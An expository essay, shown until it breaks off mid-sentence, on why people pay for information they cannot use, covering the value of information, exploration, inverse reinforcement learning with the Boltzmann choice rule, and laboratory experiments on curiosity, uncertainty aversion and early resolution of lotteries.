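# Why people seek information they cannot use, and how a value learner should model it

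## When is information useful, and what does it mean to want it for its own sake?

Information seeking means giving something up, such as money, time or comfort, to find something out. Most of the information that people and animals seek helps them decide what to do. A surgeon asks for a biopsy before deciding whether to operate, and a driver checks the traffic before choosing a road. But people also seek information that cannot change anything they will do. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) found that volunteers would give up part of their winnings to learn the result of a lottery a few seconds early.

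Researchers disagree about why people seek information they cannot use. Some conclude that people want information for its own sake. Others suspect that people explore out of a habit that is useful in ordinary life and persists where it isn't, or that the information had a use the experimenter overlooked. Psychologists and economists have argued over this for decades. The question now also matters to people who build systems meant to infer what a person wants from their choices, because such a system has to interpret a person's choice to pay for a useless answer.

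### What a test is worth

The *instrumental value* of information is the expected gain in outcomes that comes from choosing better after learning something. Pierson and Goodman (2014), in *Uncertainty and Denial*, give the classical definition: take the expected utility of the best decision made with the information, and subtract the expected utility of the best decision made without it. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the lights of the person deciding. Expected utility is the average of that number over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the possible results are $e_1, e_2, \dots$ and the person chooses among actions $a$, then

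$$\text{value of information} = \sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid e_k] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

The two sides differ only in the position of the "max". On the left, the person picks the best action for each result, while on the right they must pick one action for all possible results.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and that a doctor can treat them or leave them alone. Score the outcomes like this (the numbers are invented):

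| | Patient is ill | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 80 | 90 |
| Do not treat | 20 | 100 |

Treatment raises an ill patient's score by 60 points and lowers a healthy patient's by 10 points through side effects. Without a test, treating everyone averages 87 points per patient and treating no one averages 76, so the doctor treats everyone.

Now suppose the doctor has a test that comes out positive for 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. Of 100 patients, 41 test positive (27 ill, 14 healthy) and 59 test negative (3 ill, 56 healthy). Treatment is still clearly right for those who test positive, but the doctor now does better not to treat those who test negative. The 56 healthy people keep 10 points each and the 3 ill people lose 60 each, for a net gain of 380 points. This raises the average across all 100 patients from 87 to 90.8, so the test is worth 3.8 points per patient.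 The doctor should skip it if the expense, delay or pain of testing outweighs that gain.

If the side effects instead took only 2 points from a healthy patient's score and nothing else changed, "treat, healthy" would score 98. Holding off after a negative result would then save 112 points and lose 180, so the doctor would treat every patient, with or without the test. The average would be 92.6 points either way, so the test would have zero value. It would still be just as accurate, and a negative result would still lower the chance of disease from 30% to about 5%. The doctor would learn as much as before, but the information would no longer affect the decision to treat.

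*DECIDE-Lab*, a 2026 framework for choosing laboratory tests, states that, before costs, a test has positive value only if at least one possible result would change what the doctor does. Treating is better than not treating when the probability of disease is above a certain threshold. In this example, a negative result lowers that probability to 5%. If side effects count for 10 points, the threshold is 10/(10 + 60), or about 14%, so the doctor would not treat after a negative result. If they count for only 2 points, the threshold is about 3%, and the doctor would treat even after a negative result.

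A test's usefulness also depends on how likely the doctor already thinks the disease is. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cut-offs for this probability, a lower one, below which the doctor should neither test nor treat, and an upper one, above which the doctor should treat without testing. In the example with the 10-point side effects, if the test is free and harmless, the cut-offs are about 4% and 57%, and outside that range no result would change the doctor's decision.

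Weak evidence can be worthless for the same reason. In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023) ran a game in which players see some draws from a jar and guess whether it holds mostly red or mostly blue balls. A player who has seen three reds and one blue gains nothing by buying one or two more draws, since even two blues would only make the counts equal. Buying three more might be worthwhile. But a player who has seen two reds and expects two more free draws can gain from buying just one extra, because the three together might change the guess. So information that is useless alone may be useful when combined with other information, and an observer who does not know what else the person expects to learn can easily misjudge its value.

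### Why free information should never hurt

The value in the formula can fall to zero, but it cannot go below. The plain reason is that a person who holds a free test result can always ignore it and do what they would have done without it. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in a three-page note of 1967. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anybody should bet on a horse using more evidence and not less, if each probability is correct relative to the evidence behind it. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof, it rests on one inequality. Write $f(j,k)$ for what action $j$ contributes to expected utility through the cases where result $k$ comes up. Then

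$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

In a grid with a row for each action and a column for each result, the sum of the best entries in each column is never less than the total of the best row. With the 10-point side effects, the row for treating holds 34.2 (positive results) and 52.8 (negative results), and the row for not treating holds 19.4 and 56.6. The best entries add up to 90.8 and the best row to 87, the same 3.8-point difference as before. The two sums are equal when one action is at least as good as any other under every result.

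Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of Good's result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Torsell finds another in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell reached a broader result that compares sources of information. If one source is a garbled copy of another (the same signal with noise added), then every Bayesian agent, one who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, does at least as well with the clean source in any decision problem. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) gives a modern statement of this result. A source that reveals nothing is a completely garbled copy of any other, so any source is at least as good as none. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) treats the non-negative value of new information as a simple case of Blackwell's theorem.

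Skyrms spells out some of the conditions for this result in *The Value of Knowledge*. The person must expect to update properly on what they learn and then choose the best action. Looking must also leave the world unchanged. Skyrms's counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is. A more important condition here is that the proof assigns utility to what the chosen action brings about, but not to knowing. If a person enjoys or dreads knowing, then learning is itself an outcome, and the sums above omit its utility.

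Under that condition, standard theory predicts how people should treat *non-instrumental information*, which is information that cannot change any outcome or any choice they will make within the task. They should be indifferent to it when it is free and refuse it when they would have to give up anything to get it. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a clairvoyant who charges 100 dollars to reveal whether stock prices will rise. Paying the fee makes sense only for somebody who expects to earn more than 100 dollars by using the answer.

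Some of these predictions are easier to refute than others. An indifferent person may do anything, including look every time, so one person's preference for free but useless answers is weak evidence against the theory. A consistent tendency to look across many people is harder to explain as indifference. If only outcomes matter, paying even one cent for a useless answer is a loss, so the strongest evidence comes from experiments that put a price on looking.

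### Wanting a thing, and wanting what it leads to

A person has a *terminal preference* for something when they want it for its own sake, and an *instrumental preference* when they want it because they expect it to bring about something else they want. For example, people who put on a favourite song usually have a terminal preference for hearing it. The preference for a train ticket is instrumental, because the buyer wants the journey or something at the destination and would no longer want the ticket if the trip were cancelled.

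One way to test whether someone wants a thing for its own sake is to take away what it leads to and see whether they still want it. Golman and Loewenstein (2014), in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, similarly define curiosity as a desire for knowledge for its own sake, even without material benefit, and contrast it with the conventional desire for information as an input to decisions. Researchers try to run this test in the laboratory with information that people cannot use.

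Showing that information was non-instrumental does not show that a person had a terminal preference for it, because "non-instrumental" describes the information and the task, while "terminal" describes the person. A person might pay for the information to end the discomfort of waiting, which makes it a means to feeling calm. Or they might look out of a habit formed in situations where looking was useful. Researchers' own terms can blur this distinction. Bennett and colleagues write of an "intrinsic value" of information, but the model that best fitted their data derives that value from an aversion to prolonged uncertainty. Under the definitions used here, that sounds more like an instrumental preference, with information as a means to relief.

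### Exploring, exploiting, and the difference between reward and value

The idea of a useful habit comes from a choice that anyone who learns by experience has to make between exploiting and exploring. Exploiting means choosing what looks best given current knowledge, while exploring means trying something else to learn from it.

A visitor has two dinners left in a town. The familiar restaurant gives 6 points of enjoyment. An untried one is equally likely to give 9 or 1, which averages 5. With only one dinner left, the visitor should choose the familiar restaurant. With two, the visitor should try the new one first. That gives an average of 5 points tonight and 7.5 tomorrow, when the visitor can return to the new restaurant if it gave 9 or go back to the familiar one if it gave 1. The total is 12.5, against 12 for eating at the familiar restaurant twice. The visitor gives up an average of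 one point tonight, and the information adds an average of 1.5 points tomorrow. With ten dinners left, the totals are 72.5 and 60. On the last evening, the information has no value because there is no later choice for it to improve.

This exact calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as options and occasions multiply. A learner may instead use an *exploration heuristic*, a simple rule that favours uncertain or new options because trying them usually leads to better results, without working out whether it will in the current case. A visitor with such a rule might well try the new restaurant on the last night.

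Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error, has separate words for the two quantities in this example. *Reward* is what is wanted in itself, at the moment it arrives. *Value* is reward plus what is expected to follow. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for inferring preferences from sequences of choices, give the standard equation, here with $\gamma$ for the discount factor:

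$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The value $Q$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is the immediate reward $r$, plus the value $V$ of each situation $s'$ that might come next, weighted by its probability $p$ and discounted by $\gamma$ because it comes later. The situation has to include what the person knows, or exploring would never count as improving it. Without the discount, the new restaurant on the first of the two nights has a reward of 5 and a value of 12.5, while the familiar one has a reward of 6 and a value of 12, so the visitor is right to pick the new one despite its lower reward.

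In this notation, a terminal preference for information belongs in $r$, because finding out is rewarding in itself. If the preference is instrumental, $r$ includes no reward for finding out, and learning matters only through the better situations it leads to, whose value is in $V$.

### Reading preferences off choices

A *value learner* is a system that infers what a person wants from choices, statements or other behaviour. One established method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward function that would make observed behaviour sensible. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published real-world application, in Google Maps. Engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, so nobody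 had to set those weights by hand. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

People do not choose the same way every time, so the method needs some account of inconsistency. The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often, with some noise. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use the common form of it, the *Boltzmann rule*. In its simplest version, the probability that a person with reward function $r$ picks option $c$ is

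$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The sum runs over all the options, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best one. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and at large $\beta$ the person picks the best option almost every time. If one of two routes is one point better than the other, a person with $\beta = 1$ takes it 73% of the time, and a person with $\beta = 3$ takes it 95% of the time.

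The learner then uses Bayes' theorem to infer rewards from choices, assigning more probability to the reward functions that made the observed choice likely. Suppose it starts with equal probability on "prefers the scenic road by one point" and "prefers the fast road by one point", with $\beta = 1$. One scenic trip raises the probability of the scenic preference to 73%, and three in a row raise it to 95%.

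Interpretations of the noise differ. Economists, according to Rawat and Rust, usually attribute it to considerations that the person sees and the observer does not, while the machine-learning tradition assumes a direct preference for mixing one's choices. Neither interpretation describes someone who is trying things out in order to learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) state explicitly that the Boltzmann rule is not itself a model of exploration. Their example is a film recommender whose user is still sampling genres before settling on thrillers.

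The visitor with two dinners left would mislead a value learner in the same way. A system that took each choice as a noisy sign of reward would conclude that the visitor likes the new restaurant better, though the visitor expects to enjoy it less. Jeon and colleagues mention a variant that uses value in place of reward, which would help if the system knew how many dinners were left and what the visitor had yet to find out. Even then, more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. One that rewards knowing might fit as well as one that rewards only dinner, so the system might not be able to tell whether the visitor wants the information for its own sake or only to choose a better dinner.

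## Do people really pay for information they cannot use?

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people pay for information they cannot use, because an observer rarely knows what they might do with it. For example, doctors sometimes order tests that are unlikely to change the treatment, but they may do so to reassure a patient or protect themselves from a lawsuit. Experimenters avoid this problem by designing small games in which they control everything the information could affect.

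### Paying to feel surer of a choice

Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, gave students at New York University a choice of two boxes, A and B, one of which held $20. A computer placed the prize by flipping a coin to pick one of two urns and then drawing a ball marked A or B. In one version, the first urn held 100 A balls and the second held 60 A balls and 40 B balls. The students knew this, so they could work out that box A was the better choice whichever urn the computer had used. Its chance of holding the prize was 100% with the first urn and 60% with the second, or 80% overall. Before choosing a box, each student could pay a fee to learn which urn the computer had used.

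Of 23 students, 18 (78%) agreed to pay 50 cents. Ten agreed to pay $2, and eight agreed to pay $4, a fifth of the prize and all the spending money the experimenters had given them. Each student answered 15 such questions, with various urns and fees, and the computer then picked one to play for real. More students paid when the two urns differed more and when the fee was lower, so they were not answering at random. Every student chose box A.

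Eliaz and Schotter explain this by a "confidence effect": people like to feel sure they are choosing correctly, at the moment they choose. In their model, a person who expects to win with probability $\theta$ gets

$$V = \theta + v(\theta)$$

where the first term is the value of the prize itself (with winning scored as 1) and $v$ is the good feeling of being confident, which rises more and more steeply as $\theta$ approaches certainty. Take $v(\theta) = \theta^2$. A student who does not look chooses box A at 80% and gets 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. A student who looks will choose box A at either 100% or 60%. The prize is still worth 0.8 on average, but the confidence term now averages (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68, for a total of 1.48. If utility is proportional to money, the difference of 0.04 is worth 80 cents of a $20 prize, so this student would pay a 50-cent fee and refuse a $2 one. On this account the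 information is a means to feeling confident, which makes the preference for it instrumental.

The students might also have paid because they hadn't thought the problem through. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir offered students a discounted holiday if they paid before learning an exam result. Most gave up the discount to wait, yet once the results were out, most said they would have gone whether they passed or failed. Tversky and Shafir suggested that people often don't ask themselves in advance what they would do in each case. The students choosing a box might instead have paid to save themselves some thinking, since knowing the urn left only one case to consider. Or they might simply have liked information, as some economic models assume, in which case they should have wanted it just as much after choosing a box.

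To test these ideas, Eliaz and Schotter asked 21 other students to state which box they would choose for each urn before offering them the information. A further 21 had to choose a box first and could buy the information only afterwards. These are the shares who agreed to pay when the urns held 100 and 60 A balls:

| Fee | Before choosing a box | Before choosing, after stating a choice for each urn | After choosing a box |
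|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 78% | 52% | 5% |
| $2 | 43% | 29% | 0% |
| $4 | 35% | 19% | 0% |

About half of the students who had just worked out both cases still paid 50 cents, and all of those who paid had said they would choose A either way. So a failure to think ahead cannot explain all of the purchases, but it may explain a fair number of them. If the drop from 78% to 52% was real, a third of the original buyers paid because they hadn't thought it through, but the groups were too small to establish such a drop or rule it out. With other urns and fees the gap was usually smaller, and sometimes the students who had stated their choices paid slightly more often.

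In the last column, only one student in 21 would pay 50 cents after choosing, which Eliaz and Schotter take as evidence against a general liking for information. It is also evidence that students don't buy whatever an experimenter offers them. However, the students learned whether they had won very soon after choosing, so they had little time to enjoy knowing about the urn. In a small follow-up, Eliaz and Schotter put a delay between the choice and the result. More people paid, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

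A version with three urns gives a better idea of what the buyers wanted to know. Its 32 students could pay to ask whether the computer had used one particular urn, which could be the best, the middle or the worst. When the best urn held only A balls, the worst held 51 A balls and the fee was 50 cents, 56% of the students paid, and 72% of those who paid asked about the worst urn. They seem to have wanted to rule out bad news, even though they would still have chosen box A after hearing it.

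### Paying when there is nothing to decide

Bennett and colleagues removed the decision about boxes from the game. In each round the player had an even chance of winning 20 cents, and the computer had already fixed the result. The player saw two sets of five face-down cards and had two seconds to choose which set to watch. In the informative set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards meant a loss. In the other set, the colours were unrelated to the result. The cards turned over one at a time, three seconds apart, and the result appeared after an 18-second wait whichever set the player had chosen.

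Watching the informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters deducted only from a win, so players could never lose money by looking. But paying did lower their average winnings. A player who watched the uninformative cards won an average of 10 cents per round. One who paid 5 cents for the informative cards had an even chance of 15 cents or nothing, an average of 7.5 cents. Standard theory therefore predicts that nobody will pay for the informative cards.

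Forty people played 112 rounds each. They chose the informative cards in 43.95% of rounds and gave up 2.87% of the available winnings. They chose these cards far more than half the time when the information was free, and less often as the price rose. Bennett and colleagues also report that players chose them at a rate above zero at every price, but careless key presses alone would produce that result. The overall rate is stronger evidence. A quarter of the rounds were free, so players who always chose the information when it was free and never when it had a price would have reached only 25%. To reach 44%, they must have paid in at least a quarter of the rounds that had a price, which is probably too often for carelessness to explain.

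A second experiment with 40 new players gave nearly the same figures, 42.89% of rounds and 2.75% of winnings. This time the pace varied from one to five seconds per card, and people chose the informative set slightly more often when the cards turned over faster.

These players had no box to choose, so they had no decision to feel confident about. In Eliaz and Schotter's model, a person with no choice to make gets nothing from confidence and should never pay for it. Bennett and colleagues describe the confidence effect slightly differently, as a wish to feel surer about an earlier decision, but their game has no earlier decision either. So the confidence effect cannot fully explain why people pay for information they cannot use, though it may explain much of what the New York students did. Bennett's players did have to wait 18 seconds without knowing the outcome, which fits the model that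 best matched their choices, in which people dislike prolonged uncertainty. Cabrero, Zhu and Ludvig also reported, in *Costly curiosity* (2019), that people pay to have a gamble resolved early.

### Pain, effort and hard-earned rewards

Players may not care much about losing a few cents, so some experimenters have attached other penalties to getting information. In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) strapped a heating device to the forearms of 40 people and first found the temperatures that each person rated as low, moderate and high pain (about 5, 10 and 15 on a 20-point scale). These temperatures averaged about 38, 42 and 46°C.

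The participants then watched a series of coin flips. Before each flip they saw two possible prizes, for example 25 and 55 points, but not which prize went with which side of the coin. If they accepted a burst of heat, with two seconds at full temperature, they learned what each side was worth and so how much they had won. If they refused, they waited just as long and saw which side came up, but not what it was worth. The experimenters had told them that they would keep all their winnings whether or not they took the heat. The points were worth at most 10 Australian dollars over 96 flips, or about 10 cents a flip.

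Participants accepted even the high pain in nearly half of the rounds, and the lower levels more often. They were also more willing to accept pain when the average prize was larger and when the two prizes differed more. Accepting pain is a much greater sacrifice than giving up a cent or two, although people who sign up for a pain experiment may mind pain less than most. Players in Bennett's card game would have learned the result within seconds anyway, but people who refused the heat in this experiment never found out what they had won on that flip, so wanting to know sooner cannot be the only motive.

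Others have risked an electric shock. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which Johnny King Lau and colleagues showed hungry volunteers either magic tricks or pictures of tempting food. The volunteers could then gamble on a lottery wheel showing the odds. Winning raised their chance of later learning how the trick worked, or of eating the food, while losing raised their chance of a mild but unpleasant shock. FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama review this and similar work in *The seductive lure of curiosity* and conclude that people will pay money and risk shocks for information they cannot use. They add that people ask for information that makes them feel worse.

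People will also work for an answer, but not always very hard. In a 2009 experiment by Kang and colleagues, people waited 5 to 25 seconds, or spent scarce tokens, to see the answers to trivia questions that interested them. Spitzer, Strittmatter and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity overpowers cognitive effort avoidance tendencies*, replaced the waiting with mental work. Their 56 participants rated their curiosity about 20 trivia questions, and could then skip each answer or earn it by judging, 6 to 14 times, whether a cloud of 500 dots was drifting up or down. The task was hard because only a fifth of the dots moved together, and participants saw the answer only if they got at least 70% of the judgments right.

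Participants in the first experiment skipped 61% of the answers, but the odds that they would do the work for an answer roughly tripled when their curiosity rating rose by one standard deviation. In a second experiment, people who skipped the answer had to do an easy version of the task for the same length of time, and participants chose the hard version, with the answer, about half the time. In a third, everyone saw the answer whichever version they did, and people still chose the hard version 42% of the time, which suggests that the extra effort didn't bother them much. The first experiment is better evidence that people will work for an answer they cannot use, because those who skipped the answer there avoided all of the work and the waiting.

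Trivia is also a less clear example of information people cannot use than a lottery result is. The answers have no use within the experiment, but a person might bring one up later in conversation or at a quiz. Knowing that a coin flip earned 55 points has no obvious use like that.

Young children make such trades too. In *The Cost of Curiosity*, Lucca and Sen (2026) tested 226 children aged 3 to 6 in the United States and Turkey, who could give up rewards they had earned to learn something new. The children did not know what it would be, and it brought them no benefit. Most children (87%) gave up something, but usually the smallest amount possible. Boys gave up more than girls, and children in the United States gave up more than children in Turkey. Lucca and Sen conclude that the children were weighing what they would lose against what they would gain, rather than acting on impulse. Some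 may have given the minimum just to join in a game that an adult had set up.

Even children aged two to four will put in extra effort when there is more to find out. In *Preschoolers search longer when there is more information to be gained* (Ruggeri, 2023), they looked behind a series of doors for a hidden animal or toy that they never found, and kept going longer when they were less sure which object it was.

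### Did people know what they were buying?

These results would mean much less if people had misunderstood the games. Eliaz and Schotter asked their students afterwards why they had paid when box A was always the better choice. Most of those who gave a coherent answer had understood this. One wrote of buying "a sense of security, no matter how false or unnecessary or superfluous". Another wanted to avoid the disappointment of refusing to pay and then picking the wrong box. These students do not sound confused, though people's explanations after the fact are not always reliable.

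A few other students may have been confused. The three-urn version included a trap question about the middle urn, which held the average number of A balls, so neither answer would change the chance of winning. Five of the 32 students paid for it anyway. Among the students who chose a box before the offer, up to four of 21 picked box B, the worse one, when the urns held 60 and 51 A balls. But only one of the students who ever picked B also paid a fee, so this mistake cannot explain the purchases.

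Repetition does not clearly make people less likely to seek information they cannot use, even though it gives them the chance to notice that the answer never changes anything. When Eliaz and Schotter made the same 50-cent offer to 24 students 20 times, the students bought the information 40 times in the first five rounds and 34 times in the last five, a decline that could easily be chance. Players in the card game did not reliably change their choices over its seven blocks either, so it is unlikely that they first chose the informative cards just to learn how the game worked.

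A player who believes that looking improves the odds, even wrongly, is paying for information they think they can use. Bennett and colleagues told players that the computer had fixed the results in advance and that their choice of cards had no effect on them. In *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions*, players could pay 5 pence to see the card they would have turned over from a deck they had not chosen. The instructions stated that the rounds were independent, so the card gave no information about later ones. Players may not have believed the instructions, and some gamblers know that the odds are fixed and still feel that watching helps. But in the card game, players would have had to keep feeling this through 112 rounds in which watching made no difference.

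Boredom is harder to rule out. Meaningless cards may be dull, and people might pay a cent for something more interesting. To keep players watching both sets, Bennett and colleagues turned one card into a white X in about a tenth of the rounds. Players had to press a key within 1.5 seconds or lose a dollar. They succeeded about 97% of the time and did no worse with the meaningless cards. So they were paying attention to both sets, though they may still have found the informative one a little more engaging. If boredom matters, people should want the information less when the X appears more often, but the experiment did not vary how often it appeared.

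People might also misjudge what the informative option pays. If finding out is pleasant, a person could credit that pleasure to the option and remember it as paying better than it does. Choosing it would then be a mistake about money, and weak evidence that the person values knowing. This could not easily happen in the card game, where the price was on the screen, but in ordinary life people often have to learn prices from experience, as pigeons do in similar experiments.

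Embrey, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning*, tested this with 99 adults who made 60 choices between "Find Out Now" and "Keep It Secret". Both options won half the time, after a 20-second wait. A player who picked Find Out Now immediately saw a happy face for a win or a sad face for a loss, while Keep It Secret showed only a confused face. A win was worth about 80 points with Find Out Now and about 120 with Keep It Secret, so finding out reduced winnings by a third. Players had to discover this difference for themselves. A comparison group chose between a square and a triangle with the same two payoffs and no advance information.

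The odds of choosing the worse-paying option were 1.76 times as high when it came with information as when it did not. The margin of error ran from 1.03 to 2.98, so the effect may be slight. When Embrey and colleagues later asked the players what a win had paid, the two groups gave similar answers. In a second experiment, with 253 students, information again raised the odds of choosing the worse-paying option, this time to 1.46 times as high. Information had a smaller effect when both options paid the same. It had no detectable effect when the informative option paid more, which is odd if people simply add a fixed value for knowing.

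In that second experiment the students also estimated the payoffs both during and after the game. Most comparisons showed no difference, but in one, students overestimated the option with the lower payoff when it was informative, and in another, they underestimated the option with the higher payoff when it was informative. So misremembering the payoffs does not seem to explain why players gave up points for information. But many students gave impossible answers, and the researchers had to discard 18% of the estimates made during play, so the test could have missed a small bias.

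In both experiments, people chose the worse-paying option less as the game went on, whether or not it came with information. So they must have made some of their early choices because they didn't yet know the payoffs. Without the comparison group, an observer could easily have mistaken these choices for paying for information.

### How much people pay, and who pays

The sums are mostly tiny. In the first of the card experiments, 2.87% of the winnings comes to roughly 30 Australian cents for about an hour of play. Embrey and colleagues note that in several studies people's willingness to pay fell quickly as the cost rose. The New York students are the main exception, since a third of them agreed to pay $4 towards a choice over $20. But only one answer in 15 counted, and nobody has shown that people would give up a similar share of a month's wages.

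People also differ more than the averages suggest. Of the 24 students who received the same offer 20 times, half never bought the information. The other twelve bought it 158 times in total, or about 13 times each. The overall rate of one purchase in every three offers describes neither group well. In the card game, players gave up an average of 2.87% of their winnings, with a standard deviation of 3.21 percentage points. Since nobody could give up less than nothing, a spread that large means many players must have paid very little while a few paid much more.

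Anxiety may partly explain the difference. In the pain experiment, Bode and colleagues found that more anxious people more often accepted low pain in exchange for information (a correlation of about 0.35). They found no such link at higher levels of pain, and 40 people are too few for the result to be conclusive. They also cite a larger study in which anxious people were more willing to give up small amounts of money to learn a result.

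Stress might raise the price people will pay for information, if anxious people want to know more, or lower it, if people under stress have no attention to spare for trivial lotteries. In *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* (Bode, Jiwa and colleagues, 2023), 34 people held one hand in ice water for three minutes while an unfriendly experimenter watched and a camera showed them their own face. Another 33 people held a hand in pleasantly warm water. Both groups then bid between 0 and 5 cents to learn the result of each of 75 coin flips, much like those in the pain experiment. The computer drew a hidden price each time, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and saw the result, so people did best by bidding exactly what the information was worth to them.

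Among the participants who rated their stress, the ice-water group averaged about 6 out of 10 and the other group about 2. The ice-water group's levels of the stress hormone cortisol were also still raised after the bidding. But the two groups bid about the same. The data were about seven times more likely under a model with no effect of stress than under one with an effect, which statisticians usually call moderate evidence. In both groups, bids rose with the average prize and with the gap between the two prizes, just as acceptance of pain had. The experiment tested only one brief kind of stress. Each person also took part in only one condition, so if stress makes some people bid more and others bid less, these effects could have cancelled out.

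## What are people buying when they buy useless information?

In the card game designed by Bennett and colleagues, everyone saw the result after 18 seconds, and paying only let players see it sooner. Players who paid did not end up with more information. This counts against the simplest explanation for their purchases, which is that people like information, much as they like chocolate, and will pay to have more of it.

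### Why looking early brings no extra information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible results have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the uncertainty (or *entropy*) is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. A lottery with an even chance of winning holds 1 bit, and a lottery whose result the player knows holds none. The information a player gains at any step is the fall in $H$. Write $H_t$ for the uncertainty left after step $t$, and suppose the result always comes out by step $T$, so that $H_T = 0$. Then

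$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\,(H_{t-1} - H_t) \;=\; H_0 - H_T \;=\; H_0$$

Every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the starting uncertainty remains. In the card game, if each card is equally likely to be black or red, the average uncertainty falls like this:

| | Start | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 | Card 4 | Card 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative cards | 1 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
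| Meaningless cards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both rows drop by exactly 1 bit. A player who got a fixed reward for each bit, whenever it came, would get the same reward from either set. Like a player who cared only about money, this player would be indifferent when the informative cards were free and would refuse to pay one cent for them. So a fixed reward for each bit cannot explain why people paid. They must have cared about when the information came, or about some feeling that came with it.

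The argument applies only when people eventually learn the result anyway. In the pain experiment by Bode and colleagues, people who refused the heat never learned what they had won, so a plain reward for information could explain why others accepted the heat.

### A taste for early news

Economists have a standard way to describe someone who cares about timing. David Kreps and Evan Porteus proposed it in 1978, and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives a modern version:

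$$V_t = u(c_t) + \beta\,\phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi(V_{t+1})]\big)$$

The value of a person's prospects at time $t$ is the utility $u$ of what they consume now, plus the value of the future, discounted by $\beta$. The function $\phi$ describes the person's attitude to risk. When the future is uncertain, the person applies $\phi$ to each possible value, takes the average, and applies the inverse of $\phi$ to the result. If $\phi$ is a straight line, this is an ordinary average, and it makes no difference when the uncertainty ends. If $\phi$ is curved, the timing can change the value of the person's prospects.

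In one of Stanca's examples, a person consumes 1 unit today, 5 tomorrow, and either 10 or 0 the day after, depending on a coin flip. The coin can land tomorrow or the day after. These are amounts consumed, not income, so learning the result early doesn't help the person plan. Suppose utility equals consumption, there is no discounting, and $\phi$ is the square root. With the late flip, the last day is worth $(\tfrac12\sqrt{10} + \tfrac12\sqrt{0})^2 = 2.5$, for a total of 8.5. With the early flip, the person learns tomorrow whether the remaining total is 15 or 5, which is worth $(\tfrac12\sqrt{15} + \tfrac12\sqrt{5})^2 \approx 9.3$, for a total of about 10.3. The person would therefore give something up to have the coin land early, even though the odds and the amounts are the same.

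The formula allows for such a preference without explaining it. Bennett and colleagues rightly object that nothing in $\phi$ shows whether the person hates waiting, enjoys good news or simply likes to know. Stanca points out that the most widely used version, developed by Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, also does not fully separate a person's dislike of risk from their liking for early news. An economist who estimates one has therefore largely settled the other by assumption.

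### A price on time spent in doubt

Bennett and colleagues wanted a psychological explanation, and proposed that uncertainty is unpleasant for as long as it lasts. Their model works through the game card by card. Once a player has chosen a set of cards, the value of each position $s$ is

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s)\,\big[R(s') + V(s')\,e^{-kH(s')}\big]$$

where $R(s')$ is any money that arrives with the next position $s'$, and $H(s')$ is the uncertainty about winning from there. The number $k$ measures how much the player dislikes uncertainty. If $k$ is zero, only money counts. If $k$ is positive, every uncertain position shrinks the value of whatever lies beyond it. A player with $k = 0.1$ loses about a tenth of that value at each position where winning and losing are equally likely. Working backwards through the five cards, this player should be willing to give up about 4 cents of a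 20-cent win to see the informative set, and so would usually pay 3 cents and refuse to pay 5.

The researchers compared this model with one in which players care only about money, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and the uncertainty model scored 1,209 while the money model scored 2,212. The uncertainty model was the better model for 37 of the 40 players. It was also better overall when the researchers left out the rounds in which information was free.

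The money model was a weak baseline, though. It predicts that players will be indifferent to information when it is free and will never pay for it, so almost any model with an extra parameter for liking the informative cards would have done better. The comparison is good evidence that players valued something besides money, but not that they valued relief from uncertainty.

Bennett and colleagues say as much themselves. They point out that an appetite for information could produce the same choices as an aversion to uncertainty, and they rewrite their model with a bonus for each reduction in uncertainty in place of the penalty. The bonus they write down is the same whenever the information arrives, however, so over a whole round it adds up to the same total for both sets of cards and cannot produce a preference. To match the penalty, the bonus has to be larger for earlier information. This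 is easiest to see if the player simply loses $k$ points per bit for each step spent in doubt:

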